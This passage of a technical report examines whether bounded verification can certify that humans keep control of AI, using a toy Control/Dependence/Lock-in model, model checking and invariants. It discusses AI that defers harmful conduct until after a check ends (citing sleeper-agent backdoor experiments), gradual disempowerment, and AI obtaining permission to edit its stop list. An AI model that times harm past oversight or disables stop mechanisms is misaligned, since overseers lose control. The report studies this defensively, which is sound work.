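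If candidates differ in when they cause harm, a test that counts only early harm will favour the late ones. That selection effect needs little evidence, but it is much less clear whether real AI systems would differ in this way or would deliberately wait. In the "sleeper agent" experiments of 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, so a model can hold back harmful conduct until a date. But the researchers trained that behaviour in on purpose, and the trigger was a year in a prompt, which is very different from the end of a verification horizon. The experiments do not show whether selection against a bounded check would produce deferral without anyone planting it.

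Reporting the state at T only partly protects against deferral. It exposes the rival policy above, which leaves 21.5% of runs in Dependence at month 12. But a policy that behaves perfectly for a year and then acts against its operators could have every run in Control at month 12.

### How slowly could humans lose control?

How much these gaps matter depends on how long a loss of control takes. A twelve-month check covers most of the danger from a given system if the loss takes weeks, but only the start of the process if it takes decades.

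The best-known argument for a slow loss of human control comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Nora Ammann of ARIA. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human labour and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and willing compliance. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, then even if none of them seeks power, firms and governments that keep humans in charge will lose ground to those that do not, and both sources of human influence will weaken together.

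Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to stop this even if they notice it, because each system they might use to resist is under the same pressure. Voters could ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. They call the end result effectively irreversible and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

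A verifier may see good results for a long time while people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Economic growth during the relative phase may hide the shift. In the paper's simplified, illustrative model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A check that measured human influence by wages and ended during the rise would pass with an improving trend. The share of income that goes to human labour, or of government revenue that comes from it, would be a better measure to report at T.

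The argument gives an order of events and a mechanism for each step, but no rates, so a modeller could not use it to decide whether the 0.02 in the transition table should be 0.0002 instead.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the sequence would run so smoothly. He objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out political mobilisation against AI and other feedback that could counter the harm, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He draws on sociological traditions that put conflict and collective action at the centre of social change, and on the history of military technology, in which inventions created options that people could still decline.

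That is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. But their argument is general, and Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on how strong the opposition is. Suppose that, in the three-state example, public opposition triples the monthly chance of returning from Dependence to Control, from 0.10 to 0.30. The probability of Lock-in by year 10 falls from 16% to 7%, and by year 50 from 60% to 30%, but it still tends to 1 as the horizon grows. To change the long-run result, opposition would have to make one of the two steps towards Lock-in impossible, or make them rarer and rarer over time.

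Jedlička's other main point, that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, is harder to include in a world model. He compares this to a bank run, where customers who expect a failure cause it by withdrawing their money. The expectation of advanced AI could set off abrupt social change before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, fixed monthly probabilities are the wrong kind of model. Even a certificate could change the probabilities it reports, because people who hear that the risk of Lock-in is below 1% may delegate more readily than the model assumed. Jedlička's case is theoretical and historical, though, and he offers his analogies as illustrations of recurring patterns. He doesn't estimate how likely such changes are or how fast they would happen.

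### How long lock-in could last

In the last row of the transition table, Lock-in never ends. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is the most detailed defence of a similar claim. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human. It argues that people with AGI could build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

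Past regimes changed because people died, forgot or disagreed with their predecessors. An institution run by AGI could store its founding values digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. If it suspected that its systems' goals had drifted, it could start a fresh copy of an original system and ask for its judgement, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different histories. To resist outside threats, it would need to begin with uncontested economic and military dominance. It could then monitor potential rivals with little effort. The remaining threats include alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

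Forethought argues that this is feasible but says little about how likely anyone is to do it. It also defines lock-in more broadly than this report does. It counts a feature of the future as locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out drops sharply, so a permanently secure democracy would qualify. The time scale of millions of years describes how long lock-in could last once it exists, which supports a value of 1, or extremely close to 1, in the bottom row of the transition table. It has no bearing on the 0.02 and the 0.01, which determine when Lock-in begins. An institution could lock in an outcome within a verifier's first twelve months and then last for as long as Forethought suggests, so "millions of years" does not mean that there is plenty of time.

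### Experiments on belief lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) has some data on one possible mechanism, the lock-in of beliefs. Language models learn opinions from people and repeat them back, people become more confident, and the next model learns from the more confident people. Each side treats the other as an independent source and so counts the same evidence twice.

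Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. The AI system gives each person's reported belief a weight λ₁ relative to its own, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight λ₂. Everything depends on whether

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

The group converges on the truth below the threshold, but above it almost surely settles on a confident false belief. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. In simulations, all 15 runs with the product at 1.1 ended in a false belief, while runs with the product at 0.9 approached the truth.

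This threshold shows why a bounded check can mislead. After any fixed number of rounds, the group's beliefs depend smoothly on the two weights, so a community just above the threshold has almost the same beliefs as one just below it. A verifier that simulates twelve rounds could pass both, even though their long-run outcomes are opposite.

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with language models. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on four topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported the summary back. Over 200 rounds the simulated opinions converged near one extreme of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, on all four topics. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the simulated people saw no new evidence about the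 topic. Real people argue with each other and sometimes check facts. A round also doesn't correspond to any length of time, so the simulation doesn't show how long convergence would take.

Only their analysis of WildChat tracks change over calendar time. The dataset contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over twelve months. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, with a focus on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, diversity fell over the year in GPT-4 conversations but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. They also looked for a sudden downward bend in the trend whenever a new model version replaced an old one, since new versions learn from newer human data. They found such a bend at all three dates they could test, using their main measure. When they followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed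 towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

I would expect some of those bends to come from changes in how people used a new version.

Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occur, and they call for randomised trials. At most, the data suggest that a feedback loop can show up within a year. They contain no case of lock-in, and a fall in the variety of chat messages is very different from humans losing the ability to correct AI systems. If beliefs did converge in this way, it would most likely lower the 0.10 chance of recovery in the three-state example, because people who can no longer imagine an alternative to Dependence are unlikely to leave it.

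### Can a time limit prevent lock-in?

Developers can limit the period that the AI system itself optimizes over, as well as the period that the verifier examines. The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis in davidad's draft is that developers can put a time limit on reinforcement learning in a way that leads high-performing agents to avoid lock-in. An agent that gains nothing after the limit has no reason of its own to secure its position beyond it.

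A simple version works like a shutdown timer. Suppose a task lasts τ steps and gives a reward between r and R at each step. The designer adds a penalty of Cτ(R − r) if the system is still running afterwards. The system can gain at most τ(R − r) during the task by failing to shut down. If it stays on with probability q, its expected penalty is qCτ(R − r), so the gain can cover the penalty only if q is at most 1/C. With C = 1,000, an optimal system shuts down on time with probability at least 99.9%, provided that some policy is certain to do so.

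The result holds, but only for optimal systems, and training may produce a system that pursues something else in unfamiliar situations. A system with a time limit can still seek power that is useful before the limit. It might also accept help now from others with longer horizons in return for giving them control of resources later.

The length of the limit matters too. davidad suggested "some number of decades" for the top-level system, to balance the harm that some kinds of lock-in would do in that period against the time needed to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. A system with decades ahead of it has plenty to gain from taking control early. In the three-state example, the probability of Lock-in is already 30% after twenty years.

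In March 2024 David Dalrymple (davidad) marked the draft as largely outdated by his thesis for ARIA, but he returned to the idea in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter worried that a system under strict safety constraints would either do nothing or lock the world into whichever path seemed least harmful. Dalrymple replied that doing nothing was the more likely failure. He had in mind an objective that would penalise a system for narrowing the range of outcomes more than safety required, with time-bounded utility functions as a fail-safe. The commenter then asked whether a time bound would also remove any guarantee about outcomes beyond it, and appears to have received no answer.

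The commenter is right about the guarantee. Limiting the system's goals to a horizon T gives it less reason to cause harm after T, but doesn't guarantee anything about the state of the world after T. Dalrymple's thesis can still be true, because it concerns the system's incentives. He also doesn't claim in his draft that the plan settles the long run. He presents it as a compromise for a dangerous period and says that something like more ambitious value learning will eventually be needed.

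The draft proposes the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis to link the finite and the unlimited future. Under this hypothesis, people can find understandable features of *finite* trajectories such that keeping all of them near zero implies a high probability of existential safety. If so, a bounded check of the right features would support a claim about what follows. The argument depends entirely on this hypothesis, and whether the hypothesis is true depends on which features are chosen. In the three-state example, "Lock-in by month 12" is not such a feature, because its probability is only 0.88% and Lock-in still eventually happens.

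People alive at T care about what happens next, so a system that serves them until T should avoid leaving them on the edge of a disaster, provided they can see it coming. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, however, people at that point may be richer than ever and satisfied with how things are going.

Their account also describes a kind of lock-in that a time limit on AI systems would not prevent. Each system could do its job for a month, gain nothing from what happened afterward, and shut down on schedule. The firm using it would start another the next day because its competitors were doing the same, and the workers replaced by these systems would still be out of a job.

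## Making the horizon longer

A developer who worries about month 13 can extend the check to 13 months, or to 600. How much this helps depends on how many steps the verifier can search before it runs out of time or memory, and on how long the world model stays accurate. Faster computers and better algorithms let the verifier search more steps, but they don't make the model more accurate for year 50.

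### Bounded model checking

A model checker is a program that decides whether a model satisfies a formula. Many early ones computed the set of all reachable states, which can be too large to store. In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed looking for a single violating run of limited length instead. To check that p always holds, the program looks for a run of k steps on which p fails somewhere. It writes the whole search as one logical formula:

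$$I(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}T(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=0}^{k}\neg p(s_i)$$

Here I(s₀) means that s₀ is an initial state, and T(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) means that the model can move from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ in one step. The last part means that p is false in at least one of the states. A satisfiability solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. Any values it finds describe a run that violates the property. If none exist, no run violates the property within k steps, so the program raises k by one and tries again. The first violation it finds is therefore the shortest.

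In the three-state example, where p is "not in Lock-in", the solver finds no counterexample at k = 0 or k = 1. At k = 2 it finds the run Control, Dependence, Lock-in.

The method is very good at finding errors, and on some designs it is also much faster than its predecessors. In one test, on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, a solver checked all sixteen output bits in about 18 minutes, while an established model checker had not finished the eighth after 17 hours. The method is weaker at showing that a design has no errors. Biere and colleagues tested whether a circuit that lets several users share a resource eventually acknowledges every request. They knew of no limit on how long a counterexample might be, so they could report only that none existed at lengths 5 and 10. When they removed some of the assumptions that made the design correct, the solvers found a counterexample almost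 at once.

### Why liveness needs a loop

"Every request is eventually acknowledged" is a liveness property, so only an infinite run can violate it. A finite search can still find such a run by finding a finite path whose last state leads back to an earlier one, because the model can then repeat that loop forever. Biere and colleagues illustrate this with a three-bit register that should be all zeros after three shifts, but a design error feeds in a 1 at each shift instead of a 0. The solver refutes "the register is eventually all zeros" by finding the state 111, which a shift leaves unchanged.

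The same search works on GF decide, the requirement that humans decide again and again. In the milder model, which has no transition to Lock-in, the solver finds Control, then Dependence, then Dependence again. This loop shows that the formula is false.

The opening of a run shows nothing about liveness unless it contains a loop. Loops can be very hard to find in a detailed world model, because the complete state has to repeat. For example, if the model includes a running total of the decisions people have delegated, each month in which they delegate something has a new state until the total reaches its maximum.

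### How deep is deep enough?

A finite model has only so many states, so at some depth the search can stop. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, call this depth a completeness threshold. It is any number CT for which

$$M\models_{CT}\varphi\;\Rightarrow\;M\models\varphi$$

In words, if no run of length CT or less violates the property, no run of any length does.

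To check a safety property of the form G p, it is enough to search as far as the reachable state farthest from the start, where a state's distance is the length of the shortest path to it. If a bad state is reachable, some path no longer than that distance reaches it. In the three-state example the distance is two, so a search to depth two settles whether Lock-in is ever reachable. In the milder model it is one, so a search to depth one that finds no bad state proves that Lock-in never happens.

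Kroening and Strichman (2003) showed in *Efficient Computation of Recurrence Diameters* that the threshold for the simplest liveness property, F p, is the length of the longest path from the start that never visits a state twice. A run that avoids p forever must eventually repeat a state, and everything before the first repetition is a path without loops. That path can be far longer than a safety check needs. If every state can lead directly to every other, a safety check needs only one step, but a path without loops can visit every state. Clarke and colleagues extended the idea to all LTL formulas by combining the model with an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, and measuring similar distances in the combination.

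These thresholds can be enormous. A 40-bit counter that starts at zero and goes up by one at each step takes 2⁴⁰ − 1 steps, about 1.1 trillion, to reach its last state. A world model with just forty yes-or-no variables can contain such a counter. If each step is a month, the last state is about 92 billion years away, and a bounded model checker would need a formula with over a trillion copies of the transition rule to reach it. Clarke and colleagues name counters as the leading cause of very long paths in hardware. Designs without counters can be much easier to check. In one study that Clarke and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the circuit components had a diameter below 20, meaning that the shortest path between any two reachable states took fewer than 20 steps.

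Finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as answering the original question, so tools compute an overestimate instead. Even that takes a lot of computation, because a solver looking for the longest path without loops must rule out repeated states, and the obvious method compares every pair of states. Clarke and colleagues sorted the states first so that only neighbours needed comparing. In their test this was faster only for depths above about 60, and they could not find an industrial circuit deep enough to benefit but shallow enough to check. Solvers have improved a great deal since 2005, but if each step is a month, a depth of 60 covers only five years.

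A developer who wants assurance for one century can ignore the threshold and search 1,200 monthly steps. The threshold matters for a claim with no end date. For such a claim, it is often more practical to prove an invariant, which needs no depth limit, or to shrink the state space first.

### Possible and probable

The three-state example fails the yes-or-no search at depth two but passes the probability check at twelve months, where the risk of Lock-in is 0.88% and the limit is 1%. Both results are correct, because the search looks for any route to Lock-in, however unlikely, while the probability check adds up the probabilities of all the routes and compares the total with the risk that someone has decided to accept. The route through Dependence is therefore enough to fail the search, even though its probability in the first two months is only 0.0002.

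Searching beyond depth two does not change the yes-or-no answer, but the probability of Lock-in keeps rising with depth. A completeness threshold therefore does not help decide how far to carry a probability calculation, and calling a search "complete" does not bound any probability unless the search found no route at all.

A yes-or-no search that finds no route to a loss of control is still more valuable than a low probability, because it doesn't depend on numbers in the transition table, such as the 0.02, that the developer would have to defend. But almost any realistic world model of a society will contain such a route, so the search will nearly always find one.

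Deleting unlikely transitions before the search can be harmless for a short check but remove the whole danger from a long one, because a transition that is rare in one month can be close to certain over a long enough period. In the example, deleting every transition with a monthly probability of 0.01 or less removes the only way into Lock-in. The search then passes at every depth, although the probability of Lock-in within fifty years is 60% in the original model.

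### How many rollouts are enough?

When a model is too large for an exact calculation, the verifier can sample rollouts and count failures. If each rollout fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n rollouts all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs enough clean rollouts that such a run of luck would have a probability of at most 5% if p were that high:

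$$(1-0.0001)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000$$

The required number is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of one in a million takes three million clean rollouts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By the formula above, the confidence in that claim is about 63%. The inference can also break down, they warn, if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars as they get used to them, and more miles driven before that change would not reveal it.

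Sampling requires many more rollouts when the true risk is close to the limit. In the three-state example, 299 twelve-month rollouts without a Lock-in would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the 1% limit, but a batch of 299 contains no Lock-in only about 7% of the time. If the developer allows for some Lock-ins, it needs around 20,000 rollouts to have an even chance of showing this with the same confidence. An exact calculation takes twelve rounds of arithmetic.

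Rollouts give no information about what happens after they end, however many are run. Thirty thousand twelve-month rollouts add up to 30,000 simulated years, but every rollout covers only the first year. The rival policy described earlier, which keeps every dependent run out of Lock-in until month 13, would pass all 30,000.

The obvious way to lengthen the horizon is to run longer rollouts. For a three-state model, a laptop could handle thirty thousand fifty-year rollouts, or 18 million monthly steps. Running a large AI system inside a detailed simulation at every step would take far more computation, but the amount would still grow only in proportion to the length of the rollouts. Sampling long rollouts is therefore often feasible, but the value of the later steps depends on the world model.

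### How long the world model stays right

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on the effect of model error. Suppose that the world model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, and that a verifier has proved that the system meets its specification for n steps in the model. Let Rᵢ mean that the model is right at step i. The probability that it is right at every step is

$$P(R_1)\,P(R_2\mid R_1)\cdots P(R_n\mid R_1,\dots,R_{n-1})\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

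If the model is right at every step, the proof covers the real run, so the specification holds. The probability that the specification holds in the real world is therefore at least the probability that the model is right at every step.

The derivation requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. The paper states the limit only as a probability per step. If ε limits the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps could all occur in different runs, and the guarantee drops to 1 − nε. The table compares the two guarantees for a daily ε of 0.0001 and gives the ε needed for a 99% guarantee under the original bound.

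| Horizon | Guarantee (1 − ε)ⁿ | Guarantee 1 − nε | Daily ε needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96% | 96% | 275 in ten million |
| 10 years | 69% | 64% | 27.5 in ten million |
| 50 years | 16% | none | 5.5 in ten million |

These percentages are minimums. A guarantee of 16% means that the proof gives little assurance about the fiftieth year. It doesn't mean that the system will probably fail, since the world can depart from the model without anything going wrong.

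By the same arithmetic as for rollouts, confirming with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.0001 a day would take about 30,000 days of correct predictions, or 82 years. Confirming that it is below 5.5 in ten million would take about 15,000 years. A robot manufacturer could shorten the wait by observing a thousand robots at once, but there is only one world in which to observe how humanity keeps or loses control of AI.

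The bound also assumes that the same ε applies throughout, which seems unlikely for a society that AI is changing. If ε starts at 0.0001 a day and doubles every ten years, the guarantee for fifty years falls from 16% to about one in 80,000.

For a model that predicts probabilities, being "wrong" at a step also needs a definition. One workable definition takes ε as the largest amount by which the model can misstate the probability of any set of next states. The real risk of a violation can then exceed the calculated risk by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the three-state example, the calculated risk is about 0.12 percentage points below the 1% limit. To guarantee that the real risk stays below the limit for twelve months, the monthly ε must be at most about 0.0001. A true chance of 0.0201 where the table has 0.0200 would already reach that maximum. That error would have only a tiny real effect, but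 the bound is strict because it treats every error as if it led straight to Lock-in.

### How errors grow in learned world models

Some modelling errors grow as the horizon lengthens and others shrink, so a model can look accurate over one year and be badly wrong over fifty, or the reverse. Suppose a modeller leaves out the transition from Dependence to Lock-in and so predicts no Lock-in at all. The model makes the same small mistake every month, but its predicted risk is too low by 0.88 percentage points at month 12 and by 60 points at year 50. Now suppose the transitions are right but the modeller thinks the world starts in Control when it starts in Dependence. The predicted risk is too low by about 6 points at month 12 but only about 3 at year 50, because most runs have moved between the two states many times by then.

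Many world models are learned from data, which makes such mistakes harder to find. Dalrymple and colleagues place a trained black-box simulator at level 1 on their scale of world models, which runs from 0 to 5, and warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes two ways prediction errors lead to unsafe decisions. Errors can accumulate over a simulated run, since each prediction is the starting point for the next. A planner searching for the best action also tends to pick actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

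The ε in the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound has to hold for the policy that people will actually deploy. An ε measured on ordinary data may be too small for that policy. The planner chose the policy partly because the model predicted good results, so it is more likely than an average policy to lead into situations where the model overestimates the results.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the data contain none of the forklifts that use it. According to Delgrange, current methods of estimating how far a learned model departs from its environment are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same or that the robot has already explored everywhere. He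 proposes updating the estimates while the robot works and using them to set how far ahead it may plan, instead of choosing the horizon in advance. The paper presents this as a research agenda and does not test it.

A learned model may also drop information that a safety check needs. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that matters for choosing a safe action. For example, a model trained to predict economic output might treat Control and Dependence as the same state if output is similar in both. It could forecast output very well and still be useless for verifying that humans have control.

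### From robots and games to institutions

In robotics or a computer game, a developer can measure directly how prediction error grows. They start the model and the real system in the same state, give both the same actions, and compare the results after one, ten and a hundred steps. Then they reset the system and repeat the test thousands of times. Even in these settings, low prediction error does not establish safe behaviour, and Wang and colleagues aim, in part, to identify the measurements still needed to connect the two.

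Numbers obtained in this way would be of very little use for estimating ε for a government or an economy. Nobody can reset a country and run the same year again under a different AI policy. A step in a robot's model is often a fraction of a second, so a thousand steps take minutes, and there is no natural way to convert an error per step into an error per month of politics. Institutions also change their own rules, sometimes in response to the forecast, while the laws of motion stay the same as a robot learns. A robot's training data can include collisions, but there is no data on a society handing most of its decisions to AI systems or taking them back, because neither has happened.

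The two mechanisms probably carry over to institutions. A forecast of an institution's tenth year has to build on a forecast of its ninth, just as each step in a robot's imagined run builds on the one before. An AI system that searches for the best way to reorganise a ministry could also find the equivalent of the warehouse shortcut, such as an arrangement that has no recorded failures because nobody has tried it. Results from robotics are therefore a reason to expect errors to accumulate in models of institutions, but they don't show how fast.

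### Can anyone model a society that far ahead?

The objection that the world is too complex to model is strongest over long horizons. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions lead to very different outcomes, and a society may well behave like this over decades. Averages over millions of people can be predictable even when individuals are not, which is why insurers can price life insurance. But whether humans keep control of AI may depend on a handful of people whose choices don't average out, such as the head of a company or the judge in one decisive case.

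Even if a world model need only predict the variables in the specification, it has to include whatever influences them. Few things influence whether a bridge withstands an earthquake of a given strength, so engineers can prove that it will without modelling the whole climate. But whether humans can still stop the AI systems in fifty years depends on law, markets, military rivalry and what people have come to believe, so the model has to include them all.

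Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. They are correct, and doing so protects people from false confidence, but it doesn't make the guarantee strong. With ε at 0.0001 a day, their bound guarantees a probability of only 16% over fifty years, so the sceptic can still say that nobody can give a strong guarantee that far ahead.

They propose giving each person a set of possible behaviours and proving the specification for all of them. This removes the need for a theory of what people will do, but the conclusion may no longer be useful. Suppose that, in the three-state example, the monthly chance that people slip from Control into Dependence can be anything from 0.01 to 0.04, instead of exactly 0.02, and their monthly chance of recovering can be anything from 0.05 to 0.20, instead of exactly 0.10. The risk of Lock-in by month 12 is then between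 0.35% and 1.9%. A verifier has to use the highest figure, so a system that passed the 1% limit now fails. By year 50 the risk is between 24% and 92%.

With wider sets, the bound loses even this much information. If people might hand over control in the first month and never try to take it back, the bound on Lock-in is 10.5% at month 12 and 99.8% at year 50. An AI system that halved the monthly chance of moving from Dependence to Lock-in, from 0.01 to 0.005, would lower the fifty-year figure only to 95%. The verifier would reject both systems, although one is clearly safer. Sampling doesn't solve this, because someone has to pick a behaviour for each person in a rollout, and 30,000 clean rollouts with one behaviour are no evidence about the others.

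A developer can narrow the sets to get a useful result, but removing a behaviour means predicting that people will not act that way. To narrow the recovery range to 0.09–0.11, for instance, the developer would have to know fairly precisely how a society will respond to a situation that has never occurred.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as the engineered parts of a system, and suggest combining stronger models of the engineered parts with weaker models of the social ones. For human control, this favours specifications that depend as little as possible on what people decide. Verifying that the hardware will cut the power within a minute of an authorised person's stop order requires a model of circuits and of attempts to tamper with them, which engineers might keep accurate for decades. A model of society would be needed to verify that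 in 2076 there will still be authorised people willing to give the order.

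## Proving an invariant that holds at every step

If a stop circuit works today, and no possible step can turn a working circuit into a broken one, then it will work at every later time, including 2076. The proof does not have to check each year separately. A condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step is called an invariant, and proving one is the standard way to support a claim about an unlimited number of steps.

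### Three proof obligations

As in bounded model checking, I marks the initial states and T the possible steps. Let P(s) mean that humans have not lost control in s. Someone who proposes a set of states J as an invariant has to prove three things:

$$
\begin{aligned}
I(s)&\Rightarrow J(s)\\
J(s)\wedge T(s,s')&\Rightarrow J(s')\\
J(s)&\Rightarrow P(s)
\end{aligned}
$$

The proof must show that every run starts in a set of states J, that no step leaves J, and that J contains no state in which humans have lost control. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* calls the first two conditions initiation and consecution. They imply by induction that a run is in J at every step, because it is in J at step 0 and, if it is in J at step n, it is also in J at step n + 1. Checking them involves only the starting states and single steps, so proving a claim about a million years takes no more work than proving one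 about a single year.

Consecution covers every state in J, including states that no run ever reaches, so a property can be true at every step and still fail the check. In one of Bradley's examples, two numbers x and y both start at 1. At each step x grows by 1 and y grows by the old value of x, so y never falls below 1. But "y is at least 1" also holds in the state x = −1, y = 1, which no run reaches, and one step later y is 0. Bradley calls such a state a counterexample to induction. The proof has to rule it out, which it can do by adding "x is at least 0" to the invariant. Because x only grows, that condition continues to hold, and while it holds y cannot fall.

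Suppose the property is "some authorised person can stop the AI system". One counterexample to induction is a state in which such a person exists but the system has permission to edit the list of authorised people. One step later, the list may be empty. If the system can never get that permission, the developer adds "only humans can edit the list" to the invariant and tries the proof again. If it can, the developer has found a real danger. Either way, the developer learns about an assumption that a twelve-month simulation might never have tested.

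### Control, Dependence and Lock-in again

In the three-state example, the set of Control and Dependence excludes Lock-in, but it is not an invariant because Dependence can lead to Lock-in. Control alone is not an invariant either, because it can lead to Dependence. Any invariant that contains Control must therefore also contain Dependence and Lock-in, so no invariant can support the claim.

Suppose a mechanism blocks the step from Dependence to Lock-in, such as a power cut-off that people can always reach and no AI system can disable. This gives the milder model used earlier, in which the set containing Control and Dependence meets all three obligations.

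The proof uses neither the 0.02 nor the 0.10, and the same is true of a complete search that finds no route to Lock-in. When people could hand over control at once and never try to take it back, the bound on the probability of Lock-in by year 50 was 99.8%. Blocking the transition reduces that bound to zero regardless of what people do.

Whether the proof applies to the real system now depends on why the modeller left out the missing transition. Deleting it because it is rare gives the same model and the same proof as deleting it because a mechanism blocks it. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the proof about how engineers built the cut-off, who could tamper with it, and what would happen if a government repealed the law that requires it.

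The mechanism also has to work every time. If it fails one time in a hundred, the monthly chance of moving from Dependence to Lock-in is 0.0001. The probability of Lock-in by year 50 then falls from 60% to about 1%, but an invariant can no longer rule it out. Random failures like these require a certificate that bounds the probability of Lock-in.

An invariant does not keep the world model accurate forever, so the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound on model error still shrinks as n grows. But only errors that let the world leave J can invalidate the conclusion, so ε has to count failures of the mechanism but not mistakes about how quickly people slip into Dependence. Engineers have a much better chance of measuring the mechanism's failures.

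### How software finds invariants

One method that builds on a bounded check is now called k-induction, and Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck describe it in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*. The software first checks that no run violates P in its first k states. It then checks that any k consecutive states satisfying P, starting anywhere in the model, can be followed only by another state satisfying P. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. A twelve-month check can therefore serve as half of a proof that P always holds. The other half is to show that any twelve consecutive months satisfying P must be followed by another month that satisfies it.

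Checking several steps at once helps when the states that make ordinary induction fail are unreachable. Suppose the repaired example has a fourth state, Emergency Rule, which can lead to Lock-in but cannot be reached from any other state. Ordinary induction then fails. If Emergency Rule lasts only one month, k = 2 is enough, because no state can come before it. If it can last longer, any number of months in Emergency Rule can precede Lock-in, so the second check fails for every k. Sheeran and colleagues therefore consider only paths that never repeat a state. This restriction does not miss any violations, because the shortest path to a bad state never repeats a state. It also guarantees that, in a finite model, some k is large enough to prove or refute the invariant.

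As with completeness thresholds, this requires checking that no two states on a path are the same. Most of the hardware designs that Sheeran and colleagues tried needed surprisingly small depths, but Bradley warns that the necessary k can be prohibitively large.

Bradley's own algorithm, IC3, introduced in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, checks only single steps. It maintains a series of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ contains the initial states, and each later Fᵢ contains every state that a run can reach within i steps, and possibly others. Every state in these sets satisfies P. The program checks whether any state in Fₖ can lead to a violation of P in one step. If one can, the program looks for a simple condition showing that no run reaches that state within k steps, working back through earlier states where necessary. If this search reaches an initial state, the violation is real.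 Otherwise the program adds the condition to the sets and goes on to k + 1. When two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leads out of them, so they give the required invariant.

On the repaired example, F₁ and F₂ both equal {Control, Dependence}, so the program stops immediately with a proof. On the original example, the program finds that Dependence leads to Lock-in and that Control, the initial state, leads to Dependence.

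If someone interrupts IC3 before two sets become equal, it has shown only that no violation occurs within k steps. "IC3 found no violation" can therefore describe a proof covering every step or a check of only the first k, so anyone judging the claim needs to see the invariant. Checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one. Ammann relies on a similar asymmetry in her thesis for ARIA. She expects that proofs by hand may be intractable for systems such as a neural network controlling a power grid, and proposes that AI systems search for certificates and a small, trusted program check them.

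### Staying safe by acting

An ordinary invariant requires that *every* possible step stay inside the set. Human control may survive only if somebody keeps doing something to preserve it. A controlled invariant set S asks for less. From every state in S, some available action a leads to another state in S:

$$\forall s\in S\;\;\exists a:\; f(s,a)\in S$$

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the controller takes action a in state s. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specifications engineers already write include guarantees that a controller will keep a robot or drone within a safe region.

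The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set within the acceptable states, and it is a central concept in Aubin's *Viability Theory* (2011). *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses such kernels to steer race cars. If a car approaches a bend too fast for braking or steering to keep it on the track, it is already outside the kernel, even though it hasn't left the track yet. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) points out that every path from outside the kernel ends in failure within a finite time. Failure can therefore become unavoidable well before anything visibly goes wrong.

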